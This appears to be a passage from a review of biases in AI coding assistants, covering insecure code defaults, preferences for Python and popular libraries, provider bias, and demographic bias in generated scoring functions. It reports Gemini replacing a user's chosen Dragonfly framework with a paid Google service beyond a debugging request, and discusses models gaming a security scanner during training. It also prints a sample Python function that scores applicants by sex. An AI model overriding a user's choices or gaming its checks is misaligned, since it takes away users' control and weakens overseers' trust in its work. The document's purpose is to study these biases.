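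A separate study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, also checked whether the code worked. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, paid for the study, but according to *Checkmarx's The Weather Report*, the researchers kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Kabanov ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code. SusVibes is closer to the work of a coding agent because it places a model inside an open-source project and builds each task around a vulnerability the project once had.

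The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers. The two readings differ by only a few points because most answers worked. Lagonsin does not say how Kabanov detected the flaws, so it is unclear how many secure answers a scanner may have wrongly flagged.

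Both sponsors profit when customers worry about insecure code. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July report, recommends several Veracode products as remedies. These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with the exact percentages, especially Veracode's, because the company designed the tasks, ran the scanner and published the scores. Researchers who don't sell security products, including Pearce and colleagues, support the general finding. Sun and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in the work of current agents.

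### Insecure examples in the corpus

The simplest explanation for insecure defaults is that models learned them from a corpus full of insecure code. Pearce and colleagues relied on this explanation several times. When they asked for C code that would safely list the contents of a folder named by the user, all 21 completions were vulnerable. They took this as a sign that open-source projects contain many such unsafe calls, but they inferred this from the output and did not count examples in the corpus.

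In an experiment by Xia and Alalfi, a model trained on filtered code used the safe form of a database query. This is more direct evidence, but the experiment had only five test requests. Someone could also plant insecure examples in public code for models to learn from, but ordinary programmers have published enough insecure code to make such an attack unnecessary.

The presence of many insecure examples in public code does not by itself determine what a model will write by default. Public code often builds SQL queries by joining strings, which can allow SQL injection, yet models chose a safe query in about 83% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks. Public code also contains many safe queries, and newer corpora probably contain more of them. Later training may also have moved models away from joining strings.

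Models also did poorly in Java, passing only 30% of Veracode's tasks, compared with 63% in Python. Java is one of the most common languages in training corpora, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason. One possible explanation is that much public Java code follows older conventions, but Veracode did not test this. Testing it would require counting secure and insecure Java code in a real corpus.

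Veracode attributes the difference between the four weaknesses to the information needed to prevent each one. A parameterised query is always a safe choice, wherever the value came from, so a model can learn it as a fixed pattern. To prevent log injection, a programmer has to know whether a value came from outside the program and whether another part of the program has already cleaned it. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation of the models and says more training data will not remove it.

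That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The researchers deliberately withheld the rest of the application, so a model of any architecture would have had only one function to go on. They also avoided variable names that would give the answer away. The tests didn't cover coding agents, which can open the other files and follow a value through them. GPT-5.5's overall score implies that the best models pass at least 36% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, and if they do, the limitation isn't absolute.

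Some of these failures are also weaker evidence of bias than a joined SQL string. Cleaning an already clean value can damage it, such as by making a web page display stray symbols, so leaving it alone is sometimes correct. A cautious programmer who could not see the rest of the application would still clean it or at least ask. A model that almost never cleans the value or asks leans systematically towards the simpler code, though the right choice here is more open to disagreement than the choice between two hashes.

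### Rewards that count only working code

Training with unit tests could also preserve an insecure default. A model might use MD5 in 70% of the password functions it writes and a slow, safe hash in the other 30%. Both versions would pass the tests and earn the same reward. The standard training objective balances reward against a penalty for departing from the original model, so equal rewards leave those proportions unchanged, however long the training continues.

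Such training can still increase the amount of secure code. Suppose half of a model's answers work and a third of those are secure, so 17% of all answers are both working and secure. If training raises the working share to 90% and a third of those are still secure, the figure rises to 30%. That is within the range Kabanov found, so current models could have reached their scores by producing working code more often, without any increase in the proportion of working code that is secure.

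The published results fit this account fairly well. In Kabanov's study, the share of working code rose steeply across model generations. In Veracode's tests, nearly all code now compiles, but the security score has changed much less. Coding models and general-purpose models have similar scores, which suggests that extra training on code neither improves nor harms security, as should happen if the reward ignores security. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the most correct code ranked last for security, but this is weak evidence that the two goals conflict because the test ranked only four models.

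These comparisons are between finished products, and companies do not publish enough about the rewards they use in training to show which part of training made the difference. For example, TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that the reasoning versions of GPT-5 passed at least 70% of Veracode's tests, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason before answering, passed 52%. The article suggests that OpenAI may have tuned the reasoning models on secure code or taught them to weigh security. The extra reasoning could also have produced the gap by itself, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects.

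Veracode favours the second possibility. Across its whole series, reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%, and the company suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review. Kabanov, however, found that asking the same models to reason harder did not make their code more secure and halved the number of working solutions. Kabanov's comparison is the better test of reasoning effort because it kept the models the same. Reasoning models tend to be newer, so Veracode's five-point gap may partly reflect other improvements.

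Developers can use security-aware reinforcement learning, which adds security to the reward. During training, a scanner or a second model checks each program for vulnerabilities, and the result counts towards the score alongside the unit tests. If the safe password function earned two points more than the MD5 version and the penalty's strength were one, the safe version's share would rise from 30% to 76%.

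The security check has to count only when the program also works. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by leaving out the risky step. Veracode notes, in describing its own tests, that code that never runs the database query cannot be vulnerable to SQL injection. A model rewarded according to a scanner's results also learns to satisfy that scanner, including its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to evaluate the model with a different tool or with human reviewers, because testing it with the same scanner would make it look safer than it is.

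Fine-tuning on secure examples is simpler, because developers only have to choose the programs the model learns from. It shifts the default by making the secure form more common. But it depends on somebody recognising secure code, and the people who judge programs for human preference feedback often overlook security.

### Requests that never mention security

A programmer who asks for a login page usually wants a secure one but rarely says so. Veracode left security out of its prompts for this reason, arguing that programmers focus on what the code should do and do not always notice when a task involves a risk. If insecure code came mainly from prompts that do not mention security, adding a short reminder should prevent most of it.

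In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that asking Copilot for secure code did not help. When they added the words "in a secure manner" to their database prompt, the number of vulnerable completions went from 6 of 25 to 10. With a comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability, it was 12. The increases could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Copilot at that time continued text and had not learned to follow instructions, and comments about security fixes might well have appeared close to insecure code in its training data.

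Current models follow instructions, but a general reminder about security still has only a small effect. In Kabanov's study, telling the models to follow good security practice improved results by 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in open-source projects. More structured instructions worked better. When the models first had to write a threat model (a list of what could go wrong and how to prevent it), 43% to 49% of answers worked and were secure. Adding a separate security review of the finished code raised this to 47% to 56%.

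The structured steps probably help because they replace a vague wish with specific requirements. A threat model might specify that the program must clean file names before using them, whereas "Follow good security practice" does not identify which line matters. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they told agents how to handle one detail of a project, and a rule that named the desired option nearly always succeeded. The structured steps also gave the models more chances to catch a mistake, and they used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. A comparison using the same amount of computing on several ordinary attempts would show how much of the gain comes from the security instructions.

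Roughly half the answers still failed after a threat model and a review, so prompts that don't mention security explain only part of the problem. What the user asks for seems to matter more in 2026 than it did with the first Copilot, because current models can follow an instruction if it is specific enough. Instructions had little effect on a model trained only to continue code.

### Finding flaws and avoiding them

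Current models are good at finding vulnerabilities, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they write insecure code. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was excellent at discovering the kinds of weakness behind major cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*). SQL injection and weak password hashes are far simpler than many of these weaknesses, and introductory web security courses cover them.

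A model that is good at cybersecurity does not reliably write secure code. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its "strongest cybersecurity model yet", but *Veracode's GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that it scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5 on writing secure code. Its Python score rose 15 points, so if the test weighted its four languages equally, its average in the other three must have fallen slightly.

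In several cases that Kabanov examined closely, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it in the same answer. Some tasks involved vulnerabilities that were publicly known before the models were trained. Sun and colleagues found that agents could identify the vulnerability in most of their own insecure code when asked to review it.

Finding flaws is a different task from avoiding them, however, and a model that is good at finding them can still make many errors. A model that searches for vulnerabilities has one goal, can make many attempts and loses little when it raises a false alarm. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, said in *NYU's Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools found and patched complex vulnerabilities better than expected. He also said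 that many AI-generated bug reports amounted to "a lot of junk". A model that writes a program has to make the program work and keep every line safe, and one omission is enough to fail a security test.

The evidence therefore suggests that assistants more likely write insecure code because training has not corrected this default than because they lack the knowledge to write secure code. Models learn insecure patterns from public code, and a reward for working code does not discourage those patterns. Requests that do not mention security leave the default in place. How much each factor contributes is unknown. To measure this, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without a security reward, on filtered and unfiltered code, and then test each copy with several kinds of request.

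### Comparison with human programmers

Pearce and colleagues, Veracode and Kabanov tested only models, so their results do not show whether people would do better. The SusVibes tasks are based on vulnerabilities from real projects, so human programmers had already failed at least once on tasks that a model now passes some of the time. This comparison is unfair to the humans because the benchmark includes only tasks that somebody got wrong. The Java bugs that Jesse and colleagues used to test Codex had the same limitation.

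A fair comparison of programmers and models would give both the same unfinished functions, with the same access to the rest of the project and no mention of security. It would also have to specify which programmers it tested, since a student and a specialist in web security have very different habits. The programmers would need their usual time and tools, because many companies scan code automatically before releasing it, and a model's first answer has had no such check.

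The models' insecure code would count as biased even if people wrote equally insecure code, since the task does not justify a weak hash whoever writes it. Equal results would suggest that the models learned the habit from people. The habit can still do more harm in a model, because programmers in different companies make different mistakes, while thousands of them may now accept the same model's default. A weakness in that default can then appear in all their projects at once.

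## The preference for Python, popular libraries and certain companies' services

A model's technology preferences appear when a request doesn't specify the programming language, the libraries (packages of ready-made code that a program can import) or any outside services. When many programmers accept the same choices, more work and money go to a few tools and companies.

### Python for projects that need speed

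In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. They described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform and a web server that handles many requests at once. Python is easy to read and write, but compiled languages such as C++ and Rust usually run faster and give the programmer more control over memory. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times from prompts that did not name a language.

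Across the 40 combinations of eight models and five projects, Python was the most common language in 23 (58%) and JavaScript in eight. No model used Rust. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often, and five of those seven used it in all 100 programs.

When asked directly, the models usually recommended a different language from the one they used most. For the trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and the eighth ranked Rust first. A model's top recommendation matched its most-used language in only seven of the 40 combinations.

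A short instruction closed much of this gap. Twist and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder to list the best languages for the task and then use the list to choose one. GPT-4o-mini went from writing every trading platform in Python to writing every one in C++. With this instruction and two similar ones, the top-ranked language became the one used most often in 23 of 30 cases. The models could evidently name a more suitable language but did not use it by default, just as coding agents could find vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to review it.

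The experiment measured only which language the models chose, not whether their C++ programs worked. A model that writes poor C++ might do better to stay with Python. "Initial code" can also mean a prototype, for which running speed matters less. These are reasonable arguments for Python in general, but they are hard to reconcile with the models' own rankings, which put C++ or Rust first for the same trading platform.

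### NumPy and other established libraries

To study library choice, Twist and colleagues gave the same models 525 short Python tasks from a public benchmark. All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of the tasks in which it imported NumPy had a reference solution that did not use NumPy.

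Some of those uses of NumPy may have been justified. A reference solution is only one way to do a job, and the prompt told the models to use at least one external library. One task was to average some lists of random integers, which Python's standard library can do, but a model that had to import an external library could reasonably choose NumPy. Twist and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two models with softer instructions. The same few libraries dominated even when external libraries were optional. Their use fell clearly only when the prompt said to stick to the standard library unless something else was strictly necessary.

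Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the benchmark may account for most of the narrow range.

Their open-ended projects give better evidence. When asked for a web server in Python, the models used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%. The short tasks showed a similar gap, with pandas appearing in 58% and Polars, a newer library for much the same work, in none. Twist and colleagues picked these pairs because the newer library was gaining GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, faster. But stars measure attention rather than quality, and some of the models had little chance to learn the newer tools. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, about a year after Polars appeared.

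### Measuring a preference for certain companies

Provider bias is a model's systematic preference for the services of particular companies. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payment processing and cloud hosting. In some prompts they asked for a new program, and in the others they supplied a program that already used a particular service and asked for a change to it, such as fixing a bug or translating it into Java.

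For the new programs, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

G = Σ_i (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ_i x_i)

Here n is the number of providers and x_i is how often the model used provider i, with providers numbered from least to most used. Equal use of every provider gives a score of 0.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and uses four providers once each and a fifth 96 times. The formula multiplies these counts by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 and adds the results to get 380. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives a Gini index of 0.76.

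Zhang and colleagues give the maximum score as 1, but it is (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of providers counted. With five providers, a model that used only one of them would score 0.80. The score depends on how many providers the researchers count. If the list in the example also included five providers that the model never used, the model's score would rise from 0.76 to 0.88, even though its choices had not changed. Zhang and colleagues counted every provider that any of the seven models had used in a scenario, so one model's single use of an obscure service could raise the scores of the other six.

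The median score in the study was 0.80. With ten providers, a model could get that score by using one for 60% of its programs, another for 30% and a third for 10%. In some scenarios, models came much closer to using a single provider. In speech recognition, the average score was 0.91, and DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its programs. The lowest average, 0.66, was for programs that manage logins and identities. Comparisons between models in the same scenario are the most reliable, because the number of providers is the same. In programs that send marketing emails, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.55.

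Google was the most common provider overall, coming first in 8 to 13 of the 30 scenarios, depending on the model. It led partly because it had a suitable service in 28 scenarios, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios that all three companies served, most models favoured Amazon more often than Google. Google's own model, Gemini, was one of two exceptions. The models rarely favoured Microsoft in any scenario.

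### Replacing a service the user had chosen

The study began with a problem in a Python program that one of the researchers was writing to control lights and other household devices by voice. It used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that could run at no extra cost on speech-recognition software the researcher's organisation already had. The program failed because a few lines were missing, including the ones that loaded the commands for the lights.

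The researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to review and debug the code. Gemini rewrote the program's functions and replaced Dragonfly with Google Speech Recognition, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a paid service. The request had not mentioned Google. GPT-3.5 received the same request and only added the missing lines.

Such switches were uncommon in the full experiment. Of about 571,000 responses to prompts that included code, 11,582 (2%) replaced the original service with another provider's. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debugging and translation, which often involve rewriting a program, produced the most switches. The rate was only 0.3% when the task was to add unit tests or a new function.

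Not all the switches favoured a large company. Google's services were the most common replacement, but they accounted for 14.9% of switches, and Amazon's for 2.1%. The switching rate was highest in data visualisation, at 12.1%, where models sometimes replaced a paid service with a simple Python library. Rates also varied by original provider. Models replaced 9.7% of the services from Nuance, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute Dragonfly, but never replaced Twilio or MongoDB, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

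Some switches may even have fixed broken code, since GPT-4o had written the original programs and nobody checked that they ran. In one published example, the program used a Google service to choose a quality setting for compressing an image, then compressed it with Python's imaging library, which it had not imported. When asked to remove redundant code, GPT-4o dropped the Google service and imported the library. That went beyond the request but fixed an error. The Dragonfly case is better evidence of bias because the task called for only a few missing lines and the replacement introduced a cost.

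Even a 2% rate could matter if programmers do not notice the change. In a study of 50 people with at least two years' experience in software or research, participants rated responses with a switched service as acceptable in 87% of votes. After Zhang and colleagues showed them the Dragonfly switch and explained it, 66% called the change unnecessary and 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose.

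Clear instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested several on a small set of prompts, about half of which they had chosen because they had already caused switches. The average switching rate in this set was 30%, which is therefore not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Telling the model not to change the service lowered the rate to 20%, and naming the service it had to use lowered it to 10%. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised it to 44%. They do not explain this increase, but a model might treat such a request as permission to reconsider the user's choice.

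### What coding agents choose

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow choices of models outside agents, and suggest that agents use a wider range because they see the whole project and have more freedom.

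The comparison is uneven because the pull requests came from 1,832 projects in four programming languages. Each project already had its own libraries, and agents tend to follow existing code. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new library to a project's list of dependencies. Most of the variety may therefore come from libraries that the projects' human programmers had already chosen.

Agents can also use many different libraries and still rely heavily on a few. The testing library pytest appeared in 812 of the 1,914 Python pull requests that imported an external library (42%). React, a library for building web interfaces, appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 such requests in TypeScript and JavaScript (36%). Twist and Zhang did not compare the agents' pull requests with human ones to the same projects, which would be necessary to tell whether agents choose from a narrower range of libraries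 than people do.

Studies by the research company Amplifying come closer to testing what agents choose when the choice is left to them. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code with three models on four small starter projects. They sent it 2,430 requests, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", none of which named a tool, and could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses. In 12% of those, Claude Code wrote its own solution instead of using a product. In July, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) repeated the requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and the share of custom solutions rose to 21%.

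The table gives the most common choice in six categories. Feature flags are settings that switch a function on for some users. A cache stores results temporarily so that a program does not have to fetch or compute them again.

| Category | Three earlier Claude models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated building and testing | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
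| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Error monitoring | Sentry, 63% | Sentry, 47% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

Custom code and near-monopolies can coexist because custom code can replace some products much more easily than others. An agent can write a simple cache in a few dozen lines, but it cannot create a payment network. Claude Fable 5 also often treated its own code as temporary. All 16 of its custom caches came with a note naming Redis as a later replacement.

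Some of the concentration comes from the projects themselves, since the top choice differed between starter projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For putting an application online, Claude Fable 5 always chose Vercel for a project built with Next.js, the web framework that Vercel develops, but most often chose Docker for a Python project. A good programmer's choice would also depend on the project. The choice of GitHub Actions in all 55 answers across all four projects is harder to explain by the task, although it is a sensible choice for code already on GitHub.

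Differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Twist and colleagues told models to import a library, which ruled out writing everything from scratch. Amplifying let the agent write its own code instead, and used small new projects with few existing tools to follow. Twist and Zhang counted libraries in established projects, where most library choices had already been made. An agent could have a strong preference in an empty project and still use thousands of libraries across GitHub.

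The models are also newer, and they favour different tools. In the February study, Claude Code never picked Redux, a long-established tool for managing data in web applications, as its main choice. In another comparison, Amplifying found that Claude Code and Codex chose Ruff, a Python code checker first released in 2022, in all 90 of their answers about checking Python code. The newer models therefore do not share the older models' preference for established libraries in every category, but they still tend to settle on one tool.

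Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits when those companies worry about what agents choose. In the February study, Claude Code itself identified the main choice in each response, which could have introduced errors. Some of the samples are also small. Stripe's 100% comes from 21 answers, which would be consistent with a true rate of about 85% even if they were independent.

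### The language of the request

The human language of a request can affect the quality of the code and the choice of tools. In *Exploring Multi-Lingual Bias of Large Code Models in Code Generation* (2024), Wang and colleagues found that code models solved fewer programming problems when the instructions were in Chinese than when equivalent instructions were in English.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, tested which tools three agents chose when asked the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. One ran Claude Sonnet 5, and the other two ran the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The questions covered 12 categories in which Chinese companies offer serious alternatives to Western products, but did not mention China or any company.

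The first two columns of figures in the table show the share of choices that went to companies serving mainly the Chinese market. The last two show how often an agent's top choice changed when the researchers repeated a question in the same language and when they translated it.

| Model | Chinese companies, English question | Chinese companies, Chinese question | Top choice changed on repeating | Top choice changed on translating |
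|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 19.8% | 20.7% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9% | 25.8% | 29.6% | 47.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.8% | 30.5% | 34.9% | 60.9% |

Much of the change in top choices was ordinary variation, since the agents often answered an identical question differently. Translation raised the rate of change by about 10 percentage points for Claude, 18 for Kimi and 26 for GLM. The shift towards Chinese companies is clearer, and came mostly from answers that added a Chinese option to the Western ones rather than dropping the Western products.

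Many of these additions are sensible. Google's service for sending notifications to phones does not reach Android phones in China, and Chinese shoppers commonly pay with Alipay. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese probably has users in China, so the language is useful evidence about the task. The shift fits this explanation, since it was largest for text messages and notifications, where Western services work worst in China, and absent for search tools. The same inference would be wrong for a Chinese-speaking programmer whose customers are in Europe. It would also fail a programmer in Shanghai who asks in English, because the answer would rarely include a local service.

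### Where the preferences come from

Tools that are common in the training corpus should also be common in a model's output. But Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on GitHub is enough to explain their results. Python did not have the most contributors there until 2024, and an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. The researchers suspect that model developers include extra Python in the corpus or encourage its use in later training.

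Python's share of all code may be the wrong comparison, however. A model predicts what follows a particular kind of text, and a short request in plain English followed by a program is typical of tutorials and question-and-answer sites, where Python could be much more common than on GitHub as a whole. This could also explain why models recommend one language and then write in another. Articles that compare languages for trading systems tend to recommend C++, while beginners' examples are often in Python, so a model that predicted both kinds of text well would recommend C++ but write Python. None of these studies tested this explanation, which would require counting languages in a real training corpus by the kind of text around them.

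Zhang and colleagues could not see the corpora either, so they used market share as a rough substitute. One industry report gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the programs that the seven models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30% but Microsoft's was only 2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something besides popularity must contribute, such as the way developers select data or train the model. They also note that many of Microsoft's customers may use C#, while the tests were mostly in Python. Microsoft could therefore be rare in public Python code despite its large market share.

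The results for Chinese and English questions suggest that training data influences which products models choose. Kimi and GLM, which were built by Chinese companies, chose almost the same Western products as Claude when asked in English. If their makers had tuned them to favour Chinese products in general, that preference should have appeared in English too. It is more likely that they chose Western products because English text about software mostly discusses those products.

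Later tuning, or the instructions a company builds into its agent, could explain why some agents favour their makers' products. Ong and Vikati asked the three agents which language model a program should use. Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers, in English and Chinese. Kimi and GLM never named their own makers in English but did so in about half of their Chinese answers. Each model ran inside its maker's tool, with instructions the researchers could not see, so they could not tell whether the model or the tool led to these answers. Amplifying also reported that OpenAI's Dots agent uses OpenAI's platform by default when it builds applications.

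In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) compared the two agents on tools that their makers had bought. OpenAI owns Statsig, which provides feature flags, and Anthropic owns Bun, which runs JavaScript programs.

| Tool | Owner | Main choice of Codex | Main choice of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% | 0% |
| Bun | Anthropic | 13% | 63% |

Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers about feature flags but never put it first. Ong warns that the gaps do not prove deliberate steering, since documentation and training data could produce the same pattern. The timing of Anthropic's purchase of Bun supports this caution. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but according to Amplifying, the training data for the Claude model in this test ended in August 2025. Public writing about the purchase therefore cannot have caused the preference, although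 tuning after that date could have. A company may also buy a tool because its engineers already use and like it.

Another comparison suggests that tuning affects the choice of brand. The training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ends in the same month. On 248 shared requests, their choices matched 95% of the time on whether to write custom code or use a product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. Amplifying concludes that the training data does not determine the choice of brand. That may be right, but two corpora with the same end date can still differ, and one model's choices would also vary somewhat if it answered the same requests twice. No published test isolates the effect of human preference feedback by comparing the tools a model picks before and after that stage.

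The temperature setting had little influence. Low temperatures exaggerate an existing preference, so Twist and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1.5 to see whether higher ones would produce more variety. GPT-4o-mini used slightly more languages as the temperature rose, and Qwen2.5-Coder showed no clear change. Such small effects are expected if the preference is already very strong. A model that gives Python a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1 would still choose it 96% of the time at 1.5.

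Greater skill does not seem to remove the preference either. Zhang and colleagues ranked six of the models they tested by coding ability and found almost no correlation between ability and the Gini index (−0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1). With only six models, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The Amplifying studies are more informative because they include Claude Fable 5, which is far more capable than any model Zhang and colleagues tested and still chose a single product every time in some categories.

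Controlled experiments on agents are only beginning. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and colleagues (2026) found no earlier experiment on what makes an agent write its own code or import a library. They plan to give Claude Code and Codex the same tasks with different standing instructions, such as a file telling the agent to prefer existing libraries. The results should show how far users can change an agent's default choice, but will not show which stage of training produced that default.

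### Familiar tools and a narrowing choice

A familiar tool is often a good default. A beginner who asks for a small web server, for example, loses little by getting Flask. Established libraries have had years of bug fixes, and programmers can easily find help with them. Training data also contains more examples of these libraries, so models are likely to make fewer mistakes when using them. A new library may have changed since the model's training data ended. Twist and colleagues accept several of these benefits, including more reliable code and easier sharing between projects.

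These benefits do not justify every case. Python is poorly suited to a low-latency trading platform, and the models ranked other languages above it. In the Dragonfly example, the user had already chosen a service, so the model did not need a default. Both cases are stronger evidence of bias than the preference for pandas over Polars, since either library would usually work.

Twist and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Models write a growing share of public code, and later models learn from it, so today's favourites could become harder to displace. They did not measure this effect.

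A simple calculation shows how the loop could work. Suppose 60% of the code for some task uses library A and the rest uses library B. A model that learned these proportions exactly and wrote code at a temperature of 0.5 would use A 69% of the time. A second model trained only on that output would use A 84% of the time at the same temperature, and a third, trained only on the second's output, 96%. At a temperature of 1, the average share would stay at 60%. The narrowing in this example therefore comes from repeatedly favouring the more probable option, not from training on model output alone.

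Human code would slow the process. If half of every new corpus came from people who still used library A 60% of the time, library A's share of the corpus would level off at 75%, though the model would then use it 90% of the time. Real training is more complicated, because developers filter their data and tune their models afterwards. The shift away from Redux suggests that an established tool can still become less popular. But programmers publish code that contains a model's suggestions, so library A's share of the human half would not stay at 60% for long.

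## Generated functions that score people by sex, race or age

A preference for one company's service affects what a program costs and how well it runs. Unequal treatment affects the people whose details the program processes. Of these two Python functions for scoring job applicants, the first adds points according to sex and the second uses only experience and a professional certificate:

```python
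# Biased: sex changes the score
def score_applicant(a):
    score = 10 * a.years_experience
    if a.sex == "male":
        score += 5
    elif a.sex == "female":
        score += 3
    return score

# Fair: only job-related attributes count
def score_applicant(a):
    score = 10 * a.years_experience
    if a.has_certificate:
        score += 5
    return score
```

Researchers can test for this bias by running a function on two applicants who are identical except for their sex. The first function scores the man two points higher, while the second gives both the same score.

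The code bias score is the percentage of generated programs that give different results for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. The score depends heavily on the prompts and on which attributes the researchers count as sensitive, and both have changed since the first experiments in 2021.

### From loaded prompts to ordinary tasks

When OpenAI introduced Codex, its researchers gave the model the first line of a function, such as "def gender(x):", and read what it wrote next. The completions often allowed for only two genders. When the function was called "race", many of the common completions sorted people into a few mutually exclusive categories, and several offered only "white", "black" and "none". The researchers did not report how often these results occurred, and they warned that such prompts were leading.

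*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used even more leading prompts and counted the results. Each prompt contained two complete functions, one that picked out bad cars and one that picked out delicious apples. The prompt ended with the first line of a third function, such as "find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)", for the model to finish. In one published example, Codex selected Asian people as sick, and another model, InCoder, selected Black people.

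The researchers combined 49 adjectives with eight attributes, including religion, age and sexuality, and took ten completions of each prompt. They found biased code with a classifier trained on human judgements, rather than by running the programs, and introduced the code bias score to summarise the results.

| Model | Parameters | Code bias score | Programming problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
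| CodeGen | 350 million | 9.36% | 12.76% |
| CodeGen | 2.7 billion | 45.15% | 23.70% |
| CodeGen | 6.1 billion | 62.65% | 26.13% |
| InCoder | 1.3 billion | 23.52% | 9.00% |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 32.55% | 15.20% |
| Codex | Over 100 billion (estimated) | 82.64% | 47.03% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models learn more social bias, but the trend may partly arise because larger models are better at continuing a pattern. The prompts leave almost no fair way to finish the function, because both earlier functions compare a property with a fixed value and the annotators labelled code as discriminatory if it named a relevant group. A weak model could get a low score by writing nonsense. The adjectives also made little difference, since Codex scored about 80% to 82% with negative words and 82% with positive ones.

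In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that programmers rarely ask for functions like these. They wrote 334 more realistic requests about income, employment and health insurance. Each request listed the attributes in a real data set and included the sentence "You may choose to use any of the following attributes". They then ran the generated code on inputs that differed in one attribute and examined by hand any programs the tests could not classify.

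GPT-4 had an overall code bias score of 59.88%. Sex bias appeared in 13.47% to 49.10% of programs across the five models studied. Age bias appeared in 52.10% of GPT-4-turbo's programs. When that model answered each request five times, 84.13% of the requests produced at least one program with age bias, so a single unbiased program doesn't reliably show that the next one will be unbiased.

Huang and colleagues also counted education and occupation as sensitive attributes. An employer can have good reasons to consider an applicant's education, so some of the programs counted as biased in the overall score may be biased only by the study's definition. This objection applies less to the results for sex and race.

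By 2025, many models refused openly hostile requests like those in the 2023 experiment. *FairCode* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a benchmark, now called FairCoder, that covers hiring for 540 occupations, admission to 320 university subjects and priority for 95 medical treatments. Each prompt begins with an example function that scores people only on relevant attributes. The model must then write a similar function for records that also include a sensitive attribute.

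All 11 models tested showed some bias despite the fair example. Most handled sex and race in hiring and admissions better than age, parents' education or parents' income. When models used sex, they tended to favour women in hiring and admissions. In the medical tasks, most favoured women and Black patients.

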